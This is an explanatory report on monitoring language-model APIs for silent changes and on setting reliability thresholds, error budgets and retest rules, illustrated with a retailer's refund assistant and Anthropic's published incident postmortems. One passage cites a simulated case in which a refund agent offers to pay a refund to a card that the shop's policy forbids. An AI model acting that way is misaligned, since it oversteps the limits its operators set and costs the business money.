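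OpenAI had labelled these two versions by date, so the study didn't have to detect an unannounced change. Detecting one is harder because ordinary variation between runs can look like a change. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that a silent change in the supplier's infrastructure caused the failure, but a single failure could also be due to chance.

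### Log-probability tracking

Running a benchmark repeatedly is the obvious way to monitor an endpoint, but the cost adds up. One project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method that requests only one token of output.

Some suppliers return the log probabilities of the model's most likely choices for each token of a reply, usually between five and 20 of them. Testers can use these to detect changes that don't show up in the reply. If the probability of the model's preferred token falls from 67% to 61%, the model will usually still write the same token, but the log probability moves from −0.40 to −0.50.

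The tester repeatedly sends the prompt "x" and records the log probabilities for the first token of each reply. They fluctuate even when nothing has changed, partly because of batching, so the tester averages several replies from each period. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the tester gives it the lowest log probability on that list, because its true value can't be higher. The measure of change is then

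S = sum over tokens of |average log probability before − average log probability after| / number of tokens

| Token | Average before | Average after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.40 | −0.50 | 0.10 |
| B | −1.60 | −1.30 | 0.30 |
| C | −2.10 | −2.30 | 0.20 |

Here S is 0.60 / 3, or 0.20. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester recalculates S for many random splits of the pooled replies, as in the MMD test. If fewer than 5% of the splits give an S of 0.20 or more, the model's behaviour has probably changed.

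Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered copies of five small open models. They made the copies by training the models slightly further, removing some of the weights or adding random noise. The AUROC in the table measures how well each method distinguishes the altered copies from the originals. The costs are for hourly monitoring at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
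|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from a benchmark | 0.88 | $332 |
| Comparing longer replies to 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the difference in cost is much clearer than the difference in overall accuracy. However, log-probability tracking was more sensitive to small changes. It reliably detected the removal of about one weight in 1,000, while the algebra test was reliable only when about one in 16 was removed, and the comparison of replies only when half were.

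The researchers then checked 189 live endpoints from ten suppliers every hour for more than four months. They had no record of when the suppliers changed their models, so they used a strict rule to avoid false alarms. They compared each set of 24 hourly replies with the next 24 and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

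The study found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate varied from 2.2 a year at the supplier Fireworks to zero at OpenAI. But OpenAI's endpoints had only 6.9 years of combined tracking, so by the rule of three, its true rate could be as high as about 0.4 a year. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models whose weights are public. Public weights don't guarantee stability, because each supplier runs its own copy of the model on its own software.

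None of the suppliers the researchers contacted confirmed a specific change. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The strict rule probably missed small changes and those that a supplier introduced gradually over several days.

The method's main limitation is that few suppliers return log probabilities. Only 23% of endpoints did so among those the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many suppliers. Looking at one token can also miss a change that affects only later tokens. For example, a supplier could shorten replies at busy times without altering how they begin.

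### Detecting changes from the text alone

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026) presents a method that needs only the text of the replies. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which two or more possible first tokens are almost tied for most likely.

At a temperature of zero, a model normally begins its reply to a given prompt with the same token every time, and a small change in its weights usually has no visible effect. But when two tokens are almost tied, rounding differences determine which one the model outputs first, so both appear when the tester repeats the prompt. A small change to the model can break the tie, so that one of the tokens stops appearing.

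To find border inputs, the tester sends many short random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The tester then sends each of five border inputs 50 times to establish how often each answer normally appears. At every later check, the tester sends each of them three times and calculates

distance = ½ × sum over answers of |share before − share now|

Suppose "Yes" and "The" each made up half of the original answers to one prompt, and all three new answers are "Yes". The distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5), or 0.5. One result like this is weak evidence of a change, because an unchanged model that is equally likely to give either answer would give three identical answers 25% of the time. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about one in 1,000, so the tester averages the distances across prompts.

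On altered copies of nine open models, this method reached an AUROC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best alternative that used only text reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

The researchers also monitored 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days. They reported a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. Eight endpoints met this condition. One of the changes matched a public notice from the supplier Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B. A developer who hadn't read the notice would have received the new model's answers under the old name.

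The method doesn't work everywhere. In a search of 131 inexpensive endpoints, border inputs turned up on 78%. The method also fails when a model reasons before answering and the supplier hides the reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token. Border inputs are specific to a model, so the tester may need to find new ones after each change.

Leshin and colleagues avoid that step by using the same prompts for every model, but each check takes 800 short requests. In their tests, their system detected a new model version, different serving software and compression at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

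None of these methods can show whether a model has become better or worse. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' system detected a change at the supplier Parasail. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The switch may not have affected the quality of the answers. In one of the 37 cases from log-probability tracking, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, which was probably a superficial difference in how the software split up words. An alarm is therefore a reason for the retailer to rerun its own test cases.

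### Measuring which outcomes changed

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple measure for comparing two versions of a system. The organisation keeps a fixed set of regression cases, which are requests it reruns after every update, and calculates

outcome change = number of cases with a different outcome / total number of cases

For the refund assistant, the possible outcomes might be paying, refusing, asking for more information and referring the request to a clerk. If 30 of 500 cases have a different outcome after an update, the outcome change is 6%. This is not a failure rate, because the assistant may now correctly pay some refunds that it used to refuse, but the retailer can inspect the 30 cases. The measure misses cases where both versions pay but the new one pays the wrong amount, so Abbas and colleagues recommend checking correctness as well.

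A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the old version handles 450 of 500 cases correctly. The new version fails on 20 of those but succeeds on 25 that the old one got wrong. The success rate rises from 90% to 91%, despite the 20 negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides negative flips by all cases, which gives a rate of 4.0%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the cases the old version got right, which gives 4.4%.

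Small changes in average accuracy can hide many such reversals. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave 2,000 multiple-choice questions to successive versions of two small models, with ten runs per question. Accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. But by Cacioli's measure, performance changed reliably on 21% of questions for Llama and 28% for Qwen, with almost as many declines as improvements. Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law.

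These shares are probably too high. Cacioli counted a change of two correct answers out of ten as reliable, but a model that answers a question correctly half the time would often vary that much by chance. Still, accuracy changed by at least 40 percentage points on 71% of the questions that counted as reliably changed for Llama, and on 84% for Qwen.

Repeated runs are important here too. Cacioli's comparison of the Llama versions with one run per question missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed. Of the questions it flagged, 25% had not reliably changed.

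A retailer could try to predict which requests an update will break and send those to the old version. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs, such as low confidence in the new model's answer, but none worked best for every task and update. In one experiment, they sent the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. This did not always reduce total errors, because the new model would have answered some of those requests better.

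### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs in 2025

Suppliers rarely explain what went wrong when their models get worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, is an exception. It describes three overlapping bugs that had degraded its Claude models since August.

The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had configured for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers increased the number of misrouted requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because a user's later messages tended to go to the same server as the first.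 Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and extended the fix to most platforms by 16 September.

The second bug was a configuration error on 25 August that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Replies to English questions might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code might contain obvious errors. The bug affected three models for between three days and just over a week. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

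The third bug was the hardest to trace. To choose the next token, the software uses a fast, approximate method to find the most probable ones. A fault in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the processor, sometimes made this method drop the most probable token. Anthropic exposed the fault in late August by removing a workaround that had hidden it. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and settings, and could come and go depending on which operations had run before or whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected two other models.

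Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers check some outputs by hand, and releases changes to a small group first. None of this revealed the problem in time. The company says that its evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still pass a test. A release to a small group is also poorly suited to finding a fault that affects fewer than one request in 100, particularly if a separate change later makes the fault worse.

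Users started to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first tell their reports from the usual complaints. It started investigating late that month because the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the company didn't immediately connect the jump with that day's traffic change. Specific examples from users eventually helped it separate the three bugs, and reports about Claude Opus 3 led it to undo the faulty change for that model too.

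Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use. It also added a check for unexpected characters, replaced the approximate method with an exact one, and promised better tools for investigating user reports without compromising privacy.

### Changes to Claude Code in 2026

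Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a second series of complaints, in March and April 2026, to different causes, namely three changes in the product around the model. These changes did not affect developers who used Claude directly through Anthropic's API, so monitoring the API with either detection method would not have revealed the problem.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and the company wrongly judged this a good trade-off. It told users about the new default, but most kept it, and many complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

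A bug followed on 26 March. Claude Code normally keeps a record of the model's earlier reasoning so that the model can see why it took each step. To make it faster and cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour's break, Anthropic meant the program to delete the older reasoning once, when the user returned. The bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and users probably reached their usage limits sooner because the program had to reprocess more text.

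This bug passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April. The company later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. With access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

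The third change was an instruction that Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April, limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 words in a final reply. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests and removed lines of the prompt one at a time to measure each line's effect. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. Even a suitable test can miss a drop of that size, since reliably detecting a fall from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900 runs per version with separate samples.

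User reports were again essential. Anthropic credits people who used the program's feedback command or posted examples that engineers could reproduce. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. Her finding matches the causes Anthropic identified, although the company did not confirm all of her claims. Other users objected that Anthropic could change the system prompt without telling them, even after publishing benchmark results from an older one.

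Anthropic said that more of its staff would use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public, instead of a version for testing new features. It also said it would run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changed the system prompt, and continue to measure the effect of individual lines in the prompt. Changes that might make Claude less intelligent would go out gradually, after a trial period. These are forms of change control, which the retailer also needs for its own updates.

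### How averages hide concentrated faults

The routing bug shows that a serious fault can barely change an overall score. Anthropic hasn't published how much worse the misrouted answers were, but suppose that Claude succeeded on 90% of requests normally and 60% when they were misrouted. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall success rate would fall by only 0.24 percentage points. But someone whose whole session went to the wrong server would see four times as many failures as usual.

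By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a fall of 0.24 points would take about 250,000 runs before the change and as many after it. If engineers knew which requests had gone to the wrong servers, they would need only about 30 of those and 30 normal ones to detect the difference. An outside monitor sending 24 hourly test requests would have had only an 18% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, if its requests were misrouted at the same rate as everyone else's.

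The retailer can't see its supplier's servers, but it can record other details of each request, such as the time, the region, the software version, the length of the conversation and whether the customer resumed it after a break. It can then group requests by these details and compare failure rates between groups, as well as checking the overall rate. A bug like the one in Claude Code would be much easier to find among resumed conversations than among all conversations. With many small groups, some will look bad by chance, so the retailer should confirm any difference on new requests.

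Abbas and colleagues add that a small average loss can be harmful if it falls on rare but serious cases. They recommend applying limits on severe failures to every affected group, not just to the average.

Complaints can help the retailer decide which group to examine, though they can't give it a failure rate. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated complaints about its programming agent, Codex, although its main product measures had shown nothing wrong. The company changed its feedback tool so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that handled it, and moved all its staff to the same setup as outside users. It found no single large fault, but tests on each type of hardware showed that some older machines performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed them. It also found that Codex became less accurate when it had to summarise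 a long conversation repeatedly, and that a separate bug, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, could make the agent switch languages mid-sentence.

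## Setting thresholds and retesting after changes

The retailer has to decide in advance which results from its refund assistant are good enough and what it will do if they get worse. A measured failure rate alone doesn't determine whether to launch, restrict or withdraw the assistant.

### Defining failure and the operating conditions

*trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how language models grade agents, lists eight rules for an agent that handles refunds at an online retailer. Before issuing a refund, the agent must verify the customer's identity, look up the order, read the policy for the item and confirm eligibility. It must refund exactly the authorised amount, and refer the case to a person if the customer isn't eligible. It may use only details from the request or its own lookups, and may tell the customer only what those lookups support.

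The retailer can count any broken rule as a failure, but its list has no rule about where refunds go. In a simulated case from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer returns a $989.70 tablet bought with a gift card and asks for the refund on a Mastercard. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card on the customer's profile, but the agent offers to refund the Mastercard. The retailer therefore adds a rule for this and, as in its audits, also counts a wrongly refused refund as a failure.

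The claim covers typed requests in English about orders from the retailer's own website, handled by named versions of the model, prompt, refund policy and payment tools. It excludes phone calls and organised fraud. The retailer expects 8,000 requests every four weeks, 2% of them for more than £500.

### When human review is worth its cost

As before, e is the assistant's error rate, and the clerk corrects a share d of the wrong refunds and spoils a share f of the correct ones. If a wrong refund costs L on average and a review costs c, then, for each refund,

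expected cost without review = e × L

expected cost with review = c + (e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × f) × L

Review is cheaper when

e > (c/L + f) / (d + f)

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a simpler rule by assuming a fixed error rate r after review. Under this rule, review is worthwhile when the chance of a correct result is below 1 − r − c/L. For the refund assistant, r isn't fixed, because a clerk who sees more errors also misses more.

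Suppose a review costs £2, and the clerk corrects 80% of wrong refunds and introduces errors into 1% of correct ones. A wrong refund costs £40 on an ordinary order and £600 on a large one.

| | Ordinary refund | Large refund |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate above which review pays | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| Cost without review, at a 4% error rate | £1.60 | £24.00 |
| Cost with review, at a 4% error rate | £2.70 | £12.56 |

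On cost alone, the retailer should have clerks approve large refunds and let the assistant pay the others.

The answer depends heavily on what L includes. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) examines when a content moderation system should pass a decision to a person. It bases the cost of a missed error on the business a company loses when customers leave, and sets the cost of a review at about 0.64 of that. At that ratio, even a perfect reviewer is worth paying for only when the model is more than about 64% likely to be wrong. Harm to the people who see a hateful post counts only if it drives customers away. The retailer would make a similar mistake if it counted the money it overpays but not the trouble it causes by wrongly refusing a refund.

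The retailer could let the assistant decide when it's unsure enough to ask for help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested this with eight models on tasks such as approving loans and moderating comments. They told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be, then asked whether it would act or refer the case. GPT-5-mini acted on most cases once the accuracy passed about 53%, while the related GPT-5-nano needed about 91%. Neither size nor model family predicted the difference.

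GPT-5-mini's share of cost-optimal choices rose from 64.7% to 87.1% when it was told that a wrong action cost four times as much as a referral and was given more time to reason. Further training made a smaller model almost perfect, but only when it was given the accuracy figure, which the retailer wouldn't have for a single request. A fixed rule in the payment software, such as a £500 limit, is safer.

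### Whether requirements should rise with autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy, because a person who checks the output can stop errors before they take effect. To test this on the refund example, suppose the retailer limits the cost of undetected errors to 80p per ordinary refund, which means a final error rate of at most 2%.

| Arrangement | Highest acceptable error rate for the assistant |
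|---|---|
| The clerk corrects 80% of errors | 5.3% |
| The assistant acts without review | 2.0% |
| The clerk corrects 20% of errors | 1.3% |

The first two rows support the recommendation. An assistant with a 4% error rate stays within the 2% limit only if a careful clerk reviews its work. Until the assistant improves, this review adds £1.10 to the cost of each refund.

In the last row, however, the clerk approves almost everything and still spoils 1% of correct refunds. This review does more harm than good, so the assistant would have to be more reliable with this clerk than with no clerk. The reliability requirement should therefore depend on how many errors the review removes, not on whether there is a review. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle when classifying agents. If a bank's logs show that staff approve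 proposals by reflex, the agent moves up to a more autonomous tier, whatever its settings. The evidence includes how long approvals take, how often staff edit or reject proposals, and whether they catch planted errors.

Stakes matter as well as autonomy. Hsu and colleagues consider an agent's actions less risky if it only reads data, even with nobody supervising it, than if it drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval.

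### Minimum results for each measure

The retailer might require all of these results before launch to let the assistant pay ordinary refunds alone. The figures are illustrative, except for the 2% limit, which follows from the 80p.

| Measure | Minimum result |
|---|---|
| Correct outcome | At most 12 failures in 1,000 different requests |
| Reworded requests | At most 12 failures in 1,000 |
| Repeated runs | pass^5 of at least 95%, on 200 requests |
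| Tool faults | No double payments in 300 forced timeouts |
| Identity checks | No payments to unverified customers in 3,000 runs |
| Stated confidence | AUROC of at least 0.8, or no routing by confidence |
| Referrals | At most 20% of requests go to a clerk |

Twelve failures in 1,000, an observed rate of 1.2%, is the most that keeps the 95% upper bound below 2%. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% would pass this test about 79% of the time. With 3,000 clean identity checks, the 95% upper bound on the rate of unverified payments is below 0.1%. Lonkar warns that separate 95% bounds don't give 95% confidence that all of them hold. Four rows of the table rely on such bounds, and dividing the 5% risk equally among them raises the number of clean identity checks needed from about 3,000 to 4,400.

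A single weighted score can hide a critical weakness, though it would be simpler. Suppose identity checks count for 10% of the score. An assistant that never verifies anyone but is otherwise perfect scores 0.90, beating one that scores 0.85 on everything. Lonkar proves that any weighted average of two or more measures has this flaw, and recommends using a composite score only to rank systems that have already passed every minimum.

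Stricter minimums aren't always better. Google's *Embracing Risk* notes that extra reliability uses equipment and engineers' time that could have gone into features customers would notice. A team should therefore choose deliberately how much risk to tolerate.

### Error budgets

An error budget is the number of failures an organisation tolerates over a period:

error budget = (1 − target success rate) × number of requests

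*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives the example of an online game that receives a million requests in four weeks and has a target of 99.9%, which allows 1,000 errors. The refund assistant's target of 98% allows 160 failures in 8,000 requests.

When the game's budget runs out, the team halts all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target. Thurgood explains that changes cause roughly 70% of outages. If one incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must also investigate it and commit to at least one top-priority repair. For the retailer, that means any incident with more than 32 failures.

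Google Cloud (2018) calls a freeze a drastic last resort and suggests first agreeing to spend more of the engineers' time on reliability. A freeze suits the refund assistant even less, because the supplier can change the model and customers can change their requests even when the retailer's own software stays the same.

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) proposes adjusting the agent's autonomy instead. While more than half of the budget remains, the refund assistant could pay up to £500 alone. Once half or less remains, clerks could also approve everything over £100, and once the budget is gone, they could approve every refund until an audit comes back within the target. Paying the wrong person would have no budget, because a total treats all failures as equally severe. Telukunta and colleagues say they have run such mechanisms at a very large company, but their three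 studies classify published failures, tools and deployments, and none tests whether tying autonomy to a budget prevents failures.

Software can count a game's failed requests, but the retailer has to estimate wrong refunds from an audit. The earlier audit's estimate of 243 failures is about 50% over the budget of 160, but its 95% interval runs from about 110 to 380, so the true number could be within budget. Waiting for certainty may allow months of excess errors, and extra review is easy to reverse, so it makes sense for the retailer to act on the estimate.

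A budget also gives people a reason to manipulate the count. Staff might record a wrong refund as a customer's mistake. Thurgood's policy addresses this by requiring reliability work if misclassified errors have hidden a missed target. Engineers might make the assistant refer every difficult request to a clerk, which the limit on referrals addresses.

Retesting until something passes is harder to notice. A version with a true failure rate of 2% has about a 4% chance of passing the 1,000-request test. If engineers test ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is nearly a third. Rabanser and colleagues warn that improving the scores without fixing the underlying failures creates a false sense of security. The retailer can reduce the risk by having people outside the team do the audits and by testing the chosen version again on requests the engineers have never seen.

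### The reliability case

A reliability case is a written argument that links a claim to its conditions and evidence. Pan and colleagues recommend writing one before giving a system more autonomy, and suggest headings that the retailer could fill in like this:

| Heading | Refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Settle refund requests according to the retailer's policy |
| Operating conditions | Typed English requests about website orders; named versions; clerks approve refunds over £500 |
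| Definition of failure | Any broken rule on the list, including refusing a refund that was due |
| Measures | Failures per 1,000 requests, plus the other minimum results |
| Test evidence | 9 failures in 1,000 requests; no unverified payments in 3,000 runs |
| Monitoring | Nightly sentinel cases and a random audit every four weeks |
| Limits and expiry | No evidence on phone calls or fraud; expires after three months or a listed change |

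Once the retailer replaces the model, those nine failures describe a system that customers no longer use. Smaller changes affect only part of the evidence, so the case should list what to retest after each one.

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New model, or an alarm that the supplier has changed it | Everything |
| New prompt | Outcomes, rewording and repeated runs |
| New payment tool or database format | Tool faults, identity checks and a sample of outcomes |
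| New refund policy | Every case that depends on the changed clause, after correcting its expected answer |
| New type of request | A fresh sample of that type |
| New screen or heavier workload for clerks | The share of errors that clerks catch |

Running every test after every change would be hard to justify. The full set takes 6,300 runs, which cost £2,520 at 40p each, excluding case preparation. If the retailer edits its prompt every week, full testing would cost more than the £1,600 a week that errors would cost at the 2% limit. A fixed set of 500 regression cases costs £200 to run. If an edit breaks 1% of requests, a random set of that size has a 99% chance of including at least one broken request. That is enough to catch a bad edit, but not to renew the claim of 98% success, so the retailer could run the full set only for new models and at the three-month expiry.

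*Test Before You Deploy*, published in April 2026, proposes a similar procedure for organisations that rent a model. The organisation writes rules for what the model must do, groups its tests by type of risk, and blocks an update if any group misses its threshold. For a programming assistant, the example thresholds are a pass rate above 95% on database code, valid formatting in every reply and no security violations.

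The supporting evidence is thin. The researchers manually ran 25 prompts on seven Claude models, three to five times each. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable across models, but structured data often came back in a different form, which an overall score could have hidden. They acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and that nobody knows how many runs are enough. Five runs without a security violation can't rule out a violation rate of 45%. The procedure also can't block an unannounced update, because the new model is already answering customers by the time a test fails. The organisation can then only adjust its prompts or switch to a fallback.

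### From failure report to fix

Failure mode analysis starts before anything has gone wrong. Engineers list the ways a system could fail, the likely causes, the warning signs and the controls that would prevent or limit the damage. Pan and colleagues adapt the method to AI, and look for faults in single components, in the sequence of steps, in actions the system had no authority to take, and in the way several agents or people work together. For the refund assistant, the list might begin:

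| Failure | Likely cause | Warning sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies an old policy | The search index failed to update | A sentinel case fails | Check that the policy is in force |
| Pays twice | The assistant retries after a timeout | Two payments for one order | The payment tool rejects duplicates |
| Pays an unverified customer | Vague instructions and broad permissions | No identity check in the log | The payment tool requires proof of the check |

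The last two controls are in the payment tool, not the prompt. Pan and colleagues insist on this for actions with serious effects, because instructions can guide an agent but can't stop it.

Once the system is live, each failure goes through what engineers call a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system. Someone records the failure with its severity and the exact configuration, finds the cause, makes a repair and checks whether it worked. A new prompt or a retrained model counts as a repair. The retailer should also add the failed request to its regression cases.

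The retailer judges a repair by comparing failures per unit of exposure before and after it. Suppose the assistant made 18 double payments in 40,000 before the repair and 6 in 40,000 after it. If nothing had changed, each of the 24 double payments would have been equally likely to fall in either period, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. A drop from 9 to 4 would be much weaker evidence, because a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 27% of the time.

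Even a clear drop in failures after a repair may not be due to the repair, because teams tend to make repairs after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably have been better anyway. A longer baseline helps, as does giving the repaired version to a random half of customers. The retailer should also check that other failures haven't increased, since a payment tool that rejects duplicates might block a legitimate second refund on the same order.

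Engineers have long used these methods on other machines, but there is little evidence of how well they work for AI agents. Pan and colleagues say most of the relevant studies use simulated tasks or artificial faults, and that nobody has yet measured how much the recommended controls reduce failures in real use.

### Reliability profiles in financial services

Banks that buy agents and regulators that inspect them need to compare reliability claims from different companies. Hsu and colleagues address this need in a September 2026 working draft that the non-profit MLCommons is sponsoring. Their Agent Reliability Profile describes one deployed agent by its autonomy, the setting it works in, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it. It also lists an expiry date, the changes that would void the profile, and the minimum results the agent must meet regardless of its average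 performance. In one example, an agent that sorts financial-crime alerts may recommend a decision but not close a case, and its profile lasts at most a month.

Profiles have three levels of assurance. At the lowest, the institution compiles its own documents and settings but runs no tests. At the middle level, the institution tests the agent, and at the highest, an independent assessor tests it. Autonomy, setting, actions and controls are each given a level, and the overall level is the lowest of the four, so strong evidence on one can't make up for weak evidence on another.

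Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that institutions and suppliers have an incentive to classify their agents favourably. They propose disregarding any claim made without evidence, and using hidden, changing test cases for comparisons between institutions. They say pilots will be needed to find out whether these measures are enough.

The draft reports no results from real deployments. It leaves open how many times to repeat a test, which changes call for a full retest, and which measures best predict real incidents. The plan is to check first whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words, then to produce basic profiles for real agents. The work would stop there if the profiles proved too expensive or didn't help anyone make decisions.
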